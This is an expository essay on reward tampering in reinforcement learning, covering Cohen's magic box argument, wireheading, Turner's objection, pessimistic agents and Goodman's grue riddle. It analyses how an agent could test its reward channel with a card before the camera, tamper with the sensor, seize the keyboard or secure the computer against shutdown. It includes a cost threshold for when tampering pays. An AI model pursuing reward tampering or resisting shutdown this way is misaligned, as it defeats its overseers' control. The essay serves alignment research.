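# Inductive Biases and What a Learner Takes Its Reward to Be About

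## Reward, what it measures, and why data cannot separate them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by trial and error. After the system acts, it receives a number, called the reward, which is higher the better things went. The reward stands in for something the engineers care about, such as whether a chess program won its game or whether the code a program wrote works. During training the two usually go together, so a system that learns from the reward could end up pursuing either one. Which one it pursues depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit its data equally well. Philosophers have met related problems in the theory of induction and in the question of what a mental state is about. Machine-learning researchers have built versions of the problem that they can test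 by experiment.

### Learning from reward

At each moment the world is in some state. The learner, or agent, picks an action, which moves the world into a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which gives a probability for each available action in a given state. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The usual way to adjust them is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect some measure of error, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

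Reinforcement learning needs a variant, because nobody supplies the right action to compare with. The agent tries an action, sees what reward follows, and shifts its weights so that well-rewarded actions become more probable. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest such algorithms, the update is

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The gradient is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more probable. A large reward means a large push in that direction, a reward of zero means no push, and a negative reward pushes the other way. The reward enters only as a multiplier. Nothing in the formula feeds it to the network as an input.

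The reward can come from a person or a program. For language models it is often a program, and Verma (2026) lists typical ones in *What Broke & Why*: a unit test that runs the model's code, or a check that its answer exactly matches the known one. These programs are easy to run and consistent, but they score only what they check. In one of Verma's training runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell.

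### The signal and the measured quantity

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal picture of what can go wrong between the world and the number. The world is in state s. A principal, the person or body for whom the agent works, assesses that state with a utility function u and issues an inner reward, u(s). The agent never sees the inner reward. It receives an observed reward

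r = d(u(s))

where d stands for whatever the state of the world does to the number on its way to the agent. If the sensors are in order, d leaves the number as it is. Their running example is a chess program whose judge issues 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. If the program rewires its reward sensor so that the sensor always shows 1, then d turns every number into 1, and the program collects full reward in a lost position.

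The measured quantity is what the principal wants the reward to report, in this case whether the program has won. The signal is the physical or digital event that carries the reward to the learner. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) calls the measured quantity the "intended referent". A distinguishing case is a situation in which the signal and the measured quantity differ.

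Everitt and Hutter assume that the observed reward equals the inner reward unless the agent deliberately tampers with something. If so, ordinary training contains no distinguishing cases until the agent creates one. That assumption seems too strong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe an agent in a boat-racing game that found it could circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored highly but lost every race, even though no sensor had failed. They also imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Their version of the model therefore lets the distortion come from bugs and misjudgements as well as from tampering. Even so, points and progress went together on most courses the boat could take, so a learner may see few or none of the distinguishing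 cases that exist.

### A thousand readings from one sensor

Suppose an agent's reward is the reading on an accurate temperature sensor in a room, and that reading has equalled the room's temperature on a thousand occasions. The agent considers hypothesis T, that the reward equals the room's temperature, and hypothesis S, that the reward equals the sensor's reading. T is a distal model because the room is further up the causal chain from the agent than the sensor is, and S is a proximal model.

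Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(T | data) / P(S | data) = [P(T) / P(S)] × [P(data | T) / P(data | S)]

The left side is the posterior odds, how much more probable T is than S after the data. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, the same comparison before the data. The second bracket is the ratio of the likelihoods, which are how probable each hypothesis makes what the agent saw. Given the temperatures and readings, T and S both assign probability 1 to each of the thousand rewards, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. An agent that began at three to one in favour of the room would still be at three to one after a million more readings of the same kind.

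The readings do rule out some hypotheses. A reading of 21 rules out the hypothesis that the reward is always 20, and the first cold night rules out the hypothesis that it is the outdoor temperature. Everitt and Hutter's updating rule works this way. A candidate utility function has likelihood 1 if it yields the observed reward in the current state and 0 if it does not, so evidence eliminates the candidates that fail and leaves the ratios among the rest unchanged. Random noise does not help separate two hypotheses that treat it alike, because their likelihoods shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

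The odds change only when the hypotheses predict different rewards. Suppose someone holds a lighter under the sensor, so that it reads 45 while the room stays at 20. A reward of 45 would then refute T.

An agent that can act may also produce such evidence for itself, and Everitt and Hutter show how this goes wrong with a chess program that can reach either a neutral position or a lost one. The program considers two utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral position, but one assigns −1 to a loss and the other assigns 1. The program correctly favours the first, with probability 2/3. In the neutral position both functions yield 0, so the odds stay at two to one, as with the thermometer. But the program could instead lose on purpose and set its sensor to show 1. A reward of 1 in a lost position is impossible under the correct function and certain under the wrong one, so the program would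 become sure of the wrong function, which values the loss at 1. A program that maximises utility as it will later estimate it therefore prefers to lose.

Their remedy allows only actions after which the program's forecast of the observed reward matches its forecast of the inner reward. This rules out rigging the sensor to show 1. The program must then value losing by its original beliefs, at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and it chooses the neutral position. This result depends on the program's prior, which someone had to get right beforehand. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify a suitable prior robustly.

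A bad prior, or one that rules nothing out, cannot separate the true reward from its distortion. Everitt and colleagues proved this for an agent that considers every possible true reward and every possible distortion of it. Any true reward function with values between 0 and 1 has a mirror image, which gives 1 − x wherever the original gives x. The mirror image can be paired with a distortion that flips the number back and then applies the original distortion. This pair produces the same observed reward as the original pair in every state, so no history of actions and rewards can favour one over the other. For example, if the household robot observes a reward of 1 both for baking a cake and for standing in the shower, it may be that cakes are good and the shower has broken the sensor, or that the shower is good and the reward for cakes is corrupt.

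From this they derive that, in the worst case, every policy has at least half the regret of the worst policy, where regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy. They find this unsurprising, because allowing every distortion means assuming no connection between the signal and the quantity it measures. The result is useful because it shows that a learner needs some assumption about that connection before it sees any data.

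### Inductive bias and no free lunch

The term "bias" for such assumptions goes back to *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980), which used it for any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the training examples. Bias in this sense is not a flaw, because a learner without it could store its examples but would have no grounds for predicting anything about a new one.

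The "no free lunch" theorems make this precise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with an example. Each morning for three days, you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are eight possible three-day histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. The rule "expect more of the same" therefore does no better than "expect a change" when averaged over all eight histories.

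A learner that treats all hypotheses as equally probable cannot generalize from its data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a whole number in the same range. Suppose you have seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible values at 0. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but a uniform prior gives that guess a probability of 1/19, the same as before any data. A learner also cannot acquire the missing preference from experience alone, because generalizing from past learning problems to the next one is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

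Researchers dispute how much follows from these theorems. David Wolpert, who proved the best-known versions in the 1990s, took them to show that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average gives every possible situation the same weight, which amounts to assuming a world in which nothing can be learned, and they see no reason to assume that. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert says that the uniform weighting is a tool for proofs rather than a recommendation, and that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. A weaker claim holds on either view: for any rule that goes from data alone to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well.

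That weaker claim is enough here, though the thermometer poses a narrower problem. An agent may have an excellent bias for predicting temperatures and forecast every reading correctly, yet have no data that helps it choose between T and S. In Nelson Goodman's riddle about the invented colour word "grue", the evidence similarly fits two hypotheses equally well.

### Agents with hypotheses, and networks that reward has shaped

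Some learners literally have prior odds. The idealised agent that Cohen and colleagues analyse, for example, forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, weighs them against its observations, and plans accordingly. Anyone who knows its prior can calculate what it will take its reward to be about.

A network trained with an update like REINFORCE's may contain no such hypotheses. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) discusses algorithms that adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. It argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and that those computations need not concern reward. Suppose that a robot earns reward for putting away trash in a blue room. Turner asks why people readily imagine that it will come to care about reward rather than about blue walls. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches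 a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. The data cannot separate these possibilities, just as they could not when the likelihoods cancelled, even though the network may hold no hypotheses.

The argument has limits. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply, the writer Gwern holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, but denies that real trained systems approach it. The essay also says little about language models, which are an awkward case for its argument. A model that has read a lot about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts already has computations about reward, and training could strengthen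 them.

When predicting what a network will do, it matters more that different motivations can earn the same reward than what we call them. Mallen and Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that reinforcement learning would favour the behaviour of AIs that pursue reward, AIs with a patchwork of context-dependent habits and AIs with almost arbitrary long-term goals, so these rival forecasts share a justification. Two settings of the weights that produce the same actions throughout training earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either one. Mallen adds in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that they can still lead to radically different outcomes once the system is in use.

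When the reward data fit both the signal and the quantity it measures, something other than the reward has to determine which one the learner pursues. In a network, the candidates are its architecture, its random starting weights, the details of the update rule and, for a language model, the text it learned from first. Together they act as the prior does for an explicit reasoner, and they may produce a simplicity bias, a general tendency toward simple functions. Nobody can read the resulting odds from the weights as one can read a prior from a formula. The practical test is to put the trained network in a case where the signal and the measured quantity differ, and see which one its actions follow. They may instead follow a third feature, such as the colour red, that happened to accompany both.

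## The magic box: an agent that must guess what its reward reports

Suppose some engineers have a magic box whose screen always correctly shows how good the world is, as a fraction from 0 to 1 of how good it could be. They want an AI to make the world better, so they show it this number, let it learn how its actions change the number, and have it choose actions that raise the number. Cohen and colleagues built their 2022 argument around this thought experiment, and Michael Cohen explains it step by step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

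Nobody could choose a better measure than the box, so it removes one familiar worry, that people will reward the wrong thing. Cohen dislikes the example of the boat that circled a lagoon for points because it suggests that a more careful designer would have chosen a better reward.

The number still has to reach the agent. In Cohen's version, the engineers point a camera at the screen, and a program reads the digits from the image and sends them to the agent as its reward. They could send economic statistics over the internet instead, but some physical system would still have to carry them. Typing "make the world better" into the computer doesn't obviously help either. Cohen sees no clear way to turn that text into a program that picks actions accordingly, though he doesn't call it impossible. Language models do now act on typed instructions, but they learned to do so partly through graded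 training, and the grades also have to reach the model through some channel.

### Two models of the same reward

Every reward the agent has received so far equalled both the number on the box and the number that the camera saw. This record fits both the distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model, in which reward equals the number that the camera sees. Cohen took the names from philosophy, where the problem of distal content is how a mental state can be about a distant object rather than some nearer link in the chain of causes.

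As with the room and the temperature sensor, the record fits both models perfectly, but they lead to different plans. An agent that is sure of the distal model will try to raise the number on the box, which it can do only by improving the world. An agent that is sure of the proximal model could instead hold up a card with a 1 on it.

### Six assumptions

Cohen's argument says which of these an advanced agent would end up doing, given six assumptions.

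1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well it must use the first few runs of each game to work out what earns reward.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when information is worth paying for.
3. It has no large bias toward the distal model.
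4. It can run an experiment cheaply.
5. It has enough freedom of action that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The assumptions about control over the reward and victory over opponents affect how dangerous the agent becomes, while the first four determine what it comes to believe. Of those four, the assumption about bias matters most here, because an agent with a strong enough bias would never investigate the question. In a short article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe this assumption as the absence of "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world.

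The assumption allows the agent to think the distal model is much more likely, as long as it doesn't dismiss the proximal one. Cohen adds that the assumption can hold for an agent in one environment but not in another.

### The test, and why it can come out only one way

An agent that considers both models plausible can test them with a piece of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.6. The agent writes 0.9 on the paper and puts it between the box and the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The camera reads 0.9, and the software passes that number on as the agent's reward. Because the distal model gave this result a probability of zero, Bayes' rule eliminates that model. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera reads.

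Unlike Everitt and Hutter's chess program, which lost on purpose to rig its own evidence, this agent runs a fair test. Its conclusion is correct, because the engineers did build a system in which reward equals the camera's reading whenever the two numbers differ.

The test could not have favoured the distal model. A chain runs from the state of the world to the number on the box, the image in the camera, the number on the wire, and finally the number that the learning algorithm takes in as reward. If someone breaks the chain, the reward follows whatever lies downstream of the break, so a hypothesis that the reward reports an upstream link can meet a counterexample. Even the camera model can, if someone feeds a false number into the wire. But no break can separate the reward from the last link, because receiving a reward means taking in that number. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent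 may conclude that what satisfied people was the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

Rewards can therefore only shift the odds toward the last link. Trying to correct the signal doesn't change this. Suppose the engineers notice the paper, work out what the box really shows, and send the agent 0.6 by hand. That reward refutes the camera model, but it perfectly fits the hypothesis that reward equals whatever the engineers send.

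A learner that receives no reward number can face a similar choice. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what people do, infers what they were trying to achieve, and pursues that goal. Cohen points out that the recorded actions reliably do the people some good and also cause records of human-like behaviour to enter the machine. A system that took the second effect to be the goal would try to secure the recording equipment. He thinks a learner might find that reading less plausible from the start than the proximal model of a reward, so a bias toward the intended goal could be easier to achieve in this setting.

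The danger comes from what the agent does after the test. It can always make the camera a little safer. Cohen's example is a plan that cuts the chance of ever losing full reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. An agent that only maximises reward would take it, however much it harmed everyone else. One of the hosts asked why the agent wouldn't rewrite its own reward in memory. Cohen replied that people would then shut it down, so it would have to secure the computer as well. This part of the argument depends on the assumptions about control and opponents, and a reader can reject those and still accept the part about the paper and the camera.

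### A button for rewards that don't count

The podcast's other host suggested showing the agent sheets of paper during training and telling it that those rewards were not real. Cohen imagines doing this with a button that the engineers press to tell the computer that the current number should not count as reward.

The distal model fits this arrangement without any change. The proximal model becomes longer, because it now has to say that reward equals the number the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. The button doesn't refute the proximal model, because the agent receives no reward while someone is pressing it, and so no prediction about those moments can be wrong.

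Making the proximal model longer may help, because a learner with a simplicity prior finds it less probable with each added condition. Cohen wonders whether engineers could add enough of these complications that the agent would never consider the proximal model, and would like people to find out whether that is feasible. But twenty buttons that all set the same "ignore this" flag need only one condition between them, and the hypothesis that reward equals whatever number the algorithm finally counts as reward covers every button with no condition at all.

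### When a test is worth its cost

How large a bias would stop the agent from testing depends on what it stands to gain. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal model, g the extra reward per step it could collect if that model were true and it knew so, T the number of steps it cares about, and c the cost of the test. If the distal model is true, the agent pays c and goes back to what it was doing. Testing is worthwhile when

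p × g × T > c

Suppose the agent has already raised the number on the box to 0.9. If the proximal model is true, a card with a 1 on it would bring an extra 0.1 per step. The agent loses 0.2 in reward while it finds paper and runs the test. It considers the distal model 32 times as probable as the proximal one, so p, the probability of the proximal model, is 1/33. Over 100 steps the expected gain is 1/33 × 0.1 × 100, or about 0.30, which is more than the 0.2 lost. Over 10 steps the expected gain is only about 0.03, so the agent should leave the camera alone. The break-even point is 66 steps.

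| Steps the agent cares about | Expected gain from testing at 32 to 1 | Does a test costing 0.2 pay? | Odds for the distal model at which testing only breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | No | 4 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.30 | Yes | 49 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | Yes | 499 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,030 | Yes | 499,999 to 1 |

So the same odds of 32 to 1 are a decisive bias for an agent that looks 10 steps ahead and a negligible one for an agent that looks a million steps ahead. Cohen's example of an agent that shouldn't bother to test thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. The short horizon is part of the reason it shouldn't test. With the gain and loss above, an agent that cared about more than two billion steps would still test at odds of a billion to one.

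The reason to test also depends on the possible gain, so an agent that is failing at its task has more reason to find out whether it could get the reward some other way. If the box shows 0.2 because the agent is bad at improving the world, a card with a 1 on it would bring 0.8 more per step, and testing yields a net gain from the ninth step onward.

The calculation assumes that the test settles the question at once and that the agent would not learn the answer without it. In practice, a bird might land in front of the camera and give the agent its distinguishing case without the agent running the test.

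One response is to build agents with short horizons, which Cohen calls myopic agents. He finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world if it cares only about the next hour. But if it could break the clock in an hour and a half, so that the hour never officially ended, it might have a reason to look further ahead, and engineers would have to ask how long breaking the clock takes.

### Why a chess player would never test

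Cohen thinks his assumption about bias fails for an agent that plays chess. To that agent, "reward comes from winning" is a very short hypothesis. The proximal alternative is that a computer on a planet called Earth is simulating a chess game, and that reward arrives when the computer evaluates the game as won. An agent that knows only the board and the pieces would have to invent all of that. It would consider the idea so improbable that, if rational, it would spend no effort on it.

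The test would also be very hard to run. The agent can only make legal moves, and it has only about twenty to choose from at a time. Cohen tries to imagine it using pawn moves to spell out a message to the people watching. If its moves somehow made the computer record a win in a lost game, the agent would learn from that reward as it would from any other. But it just plays chess, because it has no reason to look for such moves.

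The necessary bias may come from having only a small world to model, as it does for the chess agent. An agent that runs errands, manages a company's computers or repairs cameras needs detailed knowledge of the physical world to do its job. Cohen argues that once an agent has that knowledge, representing the possibility that reward follows the camera rather than the box adds little complexity. This is a judgement that he does not prove. If he is right, the bias offers less protection as agents become more widely useful.

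### Turner's objection and Cohen's reply

*Reward is not the optimization target* rejects the idea that a trained agent would care about any of this. Suppose the reward for Turner's trash-collecting robot comes from a person who presses a button. In time the robot correctly works out that the button produces the reward. It still leaves the button alone, partly because it has never earned reward by thinking about the button. It can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press again, and that it would then spend its days doing that instead of putting away trash, which is a bad outcome by its current values.

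Turner's robot knows exactly where its reward comes from but doesn't act on that knowledge. Its belief about what produces reward is separate from its goal, whereas in Cohen's agent the two coincide. The formula for the value of testing doesn't apply to such a robot, because g is measured in reward and the robot isn't trying to get reward.

Turner and Cohen disagree partly because they are discussing different kinds of agent. In a note from September 2023, Turner restricts the essay to methods such as REINFORCE, whereas Cohen's agent plans ahead using a learned model of the world. But Cohen doesn't think a different training method removes the problem. If training searches hard enough for policies that earn reward, he expects it to find networks whose internal computations amount to forming and testing hypotheses.

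Cohen begins his reply in the Hear This Idea interview by setting the word "reward" aside. An agent that must master one unfamiliar game after another has to observe something that indicates how well it is doing, such as the score on the screen, and treat that observation as evidence about what it should be trying to do. Whatever people call the observation, it has a physical cause that the agent can interfere with. Cohen also doubts that a system could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to.

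Cohen then returns to the chess player. Someone else might say that the agent just wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say it believes that reward comes from winning at chess. He regards these as two descriptions of the same agent, but prefers his own because it shows that such an agent has an enormous inductive bias toward the distal model. Engineers can then ask how to produce that bias, or how to notice that a system lacks it.

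The two also disagree about evolution. Turner notes that natural selection favoured genetic fitness yet produced people who mostly care about other things, so selecting for something doesn't guarantee a creature that pursues it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and responds only to what has actually happened, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. Cohen adds that a training algorithm with a model of the world can train the policy on imagined cases that have never occurred, including ones where the usual route to reward stops working.

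Cohen's translation makes the two positions easier to compare, but it doesn't settle how often the bias occurs. Calling the bias "enormous" makes it sound improbable. In an agent with an explicit prior, someone would have to deliberately write in odds of perhaps a million to one. But a network might easily acquire the same bias if training gave it a stable goal of putting away trash before it could represent the button. In his best counterargument, Cohen expects the bias to limit what an agent can do, because an agent that becomes certain of one goal when its experience fits several will go wrong when circumstances change, as in goal misgeneralization. That seems right for agents that must discover new goals as they work, but it has less force for a robot that will only ever put away trash.

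### Pessimistic agents

An agent might also take both models seriously and still decline to test. Cohen insists on stating rational planning as a separate assumption because he has designed an agent that violates it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define the agent as follows. It ranks its models of the world by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then asks of each possible policy how much reward it would bring under the worst of the models it has kept, and picks the policy whose worst case is best:

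chosen policy = argmax over π of [ min over ν in M(β) of V(π, ν) ]

where M(β) is the set of models it has kept and V(π, ν) is the expected reward, with later rewards counting for less, from following policy π if model ν is true.

Suppose this agent has the magic box, with the box again at 0.9 and odds of 32 to 1 for the distal model. At a β of 0.99, it keeps both models. If it carries on as before, both predict 0.9 per step. If it tests, the proximal model predicts a net gain, but the distal model predicts a loss of 0.2 and no gain to offset it. The worst case is worse for testing than for carrying on, so the agent doesn't test. The number of steps makes no difference, because a larger gain under the proximal model never improves the worst case.

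The odds hardly matter either. If they are reversed, so that the agent thinks the proximal model is 32 times as probable, an agent with a threshold of 0.99 still keeps both models and still declines to tamper with the camera. With a threshold of 0.95, it would drop the distal model, whose share is only about 3%, and start tampering. The pessimistic agent therefore needs a threshold high enough to keep the distal model in the set, but not a bias toward that model.

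Cohen and Hutter make this case with an operator who enters the reward at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain by trying to seize the keyboard, because it would learn whether the reward depends on the operator's satisfaction or just on the keystrokes. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, because doing so would not satisfy the operator. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and say they have not settled the matter.

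They do prove a more general result. Take any event that has never happened and that the agent's class of models is rich enough to detect. The class then includes a copy of the true model in which reward drops to zero forever once the event occurs. Nothing the agent has seen can count against this copy, since the event has never happened. If β is high enough the copy stays in the set, and the agent avoids causing the event. The probability that it never causes the event for the first time is at least

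1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of the copy divided by w. The engineers don't have to know what the event is. The required pessimism can be extreme, however. With w at 0.01 and c at 0.001, a guarantee of 99% needs a β of 0.9999999.

An agent this cautious would never try anything new on its own, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. The agent lets the mentor choose the action when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than its own worst case, or when every option has a worst case of zero. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls toward zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability at every step, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives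 1/2, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, because the calculation is feasible only when the set of possible models is very simple. In the interview, Cohen points to RAMBO, a method by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, as a step toward one. RAMBO trains a policy to maximise expected reward while training a model of the environment to minimise it. The model must still fit past data reasonably well.

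Pessimism also doesn't remove the asymmetry between the two models. If the wind blows a sheet of paper across the camera and the reward follows the paper, this refutes the distal model for a pessimistic agent just as it does for any other, and no choice of β can restore it.

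## Green and grue emeralds: which predicates can be projected

An agent in front of the magic box needs a reason to favour one of two hypotheses that fit all its data. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what could count as such a reason, usually with an example about the colour of emeralds.

### Two predictions from one notebook

Seeing one piece of copper conduct electricity gives you some reason to think that all copper does, but learning that one man in a room is a third son gives you no reason to think that the other men there are too. The two inferences have the same form, so their form can't explain why only one is any good. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman used this pair to introduce his "new riddle of induction", best known from his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A predicate is a phrase that attributes a property, such as "is green". To project a predicate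 is to extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones, and a predicate is projectible if the observed cases give some reason to do so. Goodman wanted to know which predicates are projectible.

His test case was a word he made up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives a definition that amounts to this, where t is some future time, say the start of 2040:

x is grue if someone examines x before t and x is green, or if nobody examines x before t and x is blue.

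An emerald is grue if it is green and first examined before 2040, or if it is blue and not examined before then, so no emerald has to change colour to be grue. Suppose a gemologist examines a thousand emeralds before 2040 and records that each is green. Each is also grue, so the records fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined in 2041 will be blue, and the second predicts that it will be green. The same construction works with red or yellow in place of blue, so a rule that lets you project every predicate that fits your sample will support any prediction.

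An obvious reply is that "grue" is a cheat because its definition mentions a time. Rudolf Carnap proposed something like this in 1947, when he suggested that the projectible predicates are the purely qualitative ones, whose definitions mention no particular time or place. Goodman answered with a second invented word. An object is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Now imagine people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. They would have to define our words like this:

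x is green if someone examines x before t and x is grue, or if nobody examines x before t and x is bleen.

For speakers whose basic color words are "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" mentions a time. Their definitions of "green" and "blue" have the same form as our definitions of "grue" and "bleen", so an objection to the wording of one pair applies equally to the other.

Richard Swinburne tried to rescue the reply in 1968 by asking how people tell whether a word applies. You can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but you can't tell that it is grue. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, find two faults in this. Swinburne's rule blocks some good inferences, such as projecting "was born in France" from a random sample, because the predicate mentions a place. It also allows some bad ones. Suppose you write down an exact description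 of everyone in your sample and form the predicate "fits one of these descriptions or is seven feet tall". Everyone in the sample satisfies it, and it mentions no time or place. But no two people are exactly alike, so nobody outside the sample fits a description, and projecting the predicate would lead you to expect everyone else to be seven feet tall.

### The same trick with a box and a card

None of these philosophers was writing about reward, but Goodman's construction applies to the magic box almost unchanged. Suppose a card with a number on it sits beside the box. At any moment, the camera captures either the box's number or the card's, but not both.

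| Emeralds | Magic box |
|---|---|
| Green | The number on the box |
| Blue | The number on the card |
| Grue | The number the camera sees |
| Bleen | The number hidden from the camera |
| Someone examines it before t | The camera has a clear view of the box |

In a language whose basic words are "box number" and "card number", the seen number is the box number while the view is clear and the card number otherwise. In a language whose basic words are "seen number" and "hidden number", the box number is the seen number while the view is clear and the hidden number otherwise. The two definitions are equally long. To an agent that describes everything in terms of its own inputs, the box number, which the engineers care about, looks as contrived as grue does to us.

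Swinburne's test makes things worse for the engineers because, by this test, the seen number is the analogue of green. An agent that knows the box only through the camera can tell the seen number without knowing where the card is, but it has to know where the card is to tell the box number.

### Goodman's answer: what people have projected before

Goodman thought that nobody could justify induction from the outside and that nobody needed to. People justify a rule of inference by checking it against the inferences they accept, and they sometimes give up an inference because it breaks a rule they don't want to change. So he set out to describe how people choose which predicates to project.

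Goodman starts with a hypothesis's record. A hypothesis is supported if some examined cases fit it, violated if some examined case contradicts it, and exhausted if there are no unexamined cases left to predict. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have equally good records, since both are supported and neither is violated or exhausted.

Goodman breaks the tie by entrenchment, which measures how often people have actually projected a predicate in the past. Projections of other predicates that cover exactly the same things also count, and a new predicate can inherit some entrenchment from an older one from which it derives. When two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. People have projected "green" countless times and "grue" hardly ever, so the green hypothesis wins. Goodman then sorts hypotheses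 into three classes:

- A hypothesis is projectible if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and better entrenched rivals override every hypothesis that conflicts with it.
- It is unprojectible if it lacks support, has a counterexample, has no cases left, or loses to a better entrenched rival.
- It is nonprojectible if it and a conflicting hypothesis both have good records and neither overrides the other.

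The main objection to Goodman's answer is that it seems to rest on a historical accident. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, remarks that the entrenchment of "green" might, for all we know, reflect an arbitrary turn in history. By Goodman's rule, a community that had projected "grue" for centuries would be right to continue. Goodman accepted that projectibility depends on the language people have used.

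Suppose an agent gets a temperature sensor's reading as its reward. After a thousand readings, the hypotheses "reward equals the room's temperature" and "reward equals the sensor's reading" both have good records. Engineers routinely project sensor readings, voltages and test scores, just as everyone projects temperatures, so neither predicate is clearly better entrenched. Under the rule, neither hypothesis overrides the other, so both are nonprojectible.

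The comparison with grue breaks down here. A good enough ban on odd predicates would rule out "grue", which nobody needs, and also "reward equals the room's temperature until 2040 and the sensor's reading after that". It would not rule out the plain hypothesis that reward equals the sensor's reading, because a reading is an ordinary thing to make predictions about. In the case of the magic box, entrenchment may even favour the wrong hypothesis, since people have projected voltages from samples for well over a century but seldom do this with how good the world is, even though they argue about it.

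It is also unclear whose past projections should count. A network that starts from random weights does not belong to a community of speakers. A language model is better placed because it first learns from text full of other people's projections.

### Similarity and natural properties

W. V. Quine tried to explain why "green" became entrenched. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), he argued that people are born with a sense of which things are alike. Two green emeralds strike us as more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. Quine thought natural selection shaped this sense, because creatures that grouped things in unhelpful ways made bad predictions and left fewer descendants.

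Buckner objects that this gives us a practical reason to trust our own sense of similarity but doesn't show that other predicates would fail. Quine himself expected mature sciences to drop the notion of similarity piece by piece.

Quine's argument also needs cases that distinguish the candidate concepts, which reward training may lack. An animal that ate every red berry would sooner or later eat a poisonous one, so selection could favour animals that tracked food over animals that tracked redness. If the signal and the measured quantity never differ in training, training can't select between them in this way. A sense of similarity also works only as well as it fits the surroundings, and a capable agent can change its surroundings. If it boarded up every window and left one screen showing a temperature, the number on the screen would become the convenient concept, and the agent would have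 to infer the weather outside from it.

David Lewis wanted an answer that didn't depend on anyone's history. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists unnaturalness as one diagnosis of what is wrong with "grue", and the best-known account of what makes a property natural is Lewis's "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). Any collection of things, however random, has some property in common in a thin sense. Lewis held that only a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that things which share them really do resemble one another. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Green is then more natural than grue whichever language you speak.

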